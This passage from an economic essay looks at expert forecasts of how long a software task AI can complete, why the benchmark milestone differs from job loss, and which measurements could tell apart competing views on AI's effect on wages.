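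The institute polled the panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, half a year before Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The panel also predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

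The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the length kept doubling every four months, as The Next Web reported it had been, it would go from three hours to eight in less than six months. This is a good reason to think the panel's forecasts for software were too slow. It is weaker evidence about the 2050 forecast, because that covers every office occupation, including ones that are hard to test.

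The panel's milestone also differs from the point at which people lose their jobs. An AI that cost five times as much as a lawyer would count, but few law firms would replace their lawyers with it. If an AI were only as good as an average lawyer, it could take much of lawyers' work at a hundredth of the price without meeting the milestone.

### Why high employment settles so little

Krugman observed that nearly everyone in the United States who wants a job has one. Most views about AI and wages predict this for the present, so it does little to show which of them is right.

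Smith expects people to have work while compute is scarce, as it is now. Narayanan expects the same while organizations are slow to change, and Restrepo expects it even after AI can do everything. The wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe comes only once machines can do most tasks. Today's AI fails at most freelance projects, so it has probably not reached that point, and current employment can't show whether wages would collapse if it did.

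Some measurements would distinguish between the views better than the unemployment rate does:

- What happens to fees for work that AI can now do well. If AI is a close substitute, fees should fall toward its cost, and keep falling as it gets cheaper. If customers value a human, they should go on paying more even when they can't tell the two results apart. Researchers could test this by telling only some clients which work came from a person.
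- How the price of compute changes as companies build more of it, which Smith and his critics disagree about. The increase in chip rents in early 2026 favors Smith, but the price of an AI-completed task matters more to a worker than the price of a chip.
- How many hours of human work go into each finished product, including the time people spend checking AI. If these hours level off, people are probably still necessary for something. If they keep falling while quality holds up, as they may be starting to do in code review, checking offers little protection.
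- What displaced workers earn two or three years later, compared with their old pay.
- How the labor share compares with typical wages after rent and energy bills. A falling share with steady wages would fit Restrepo's model. If wages also fell behind the price of housing and electricity, that would support Korinek's and Barnett's fear that AI will outbid people for what they need.

National averages would be slow to show any of this, because the jobs AI does well are still a small part of the economy. Researchers could learn more by tracking specific kinds of work, such as the basic charts Epoch's staff used to make themselves, from the month AI first does that work acceptably.
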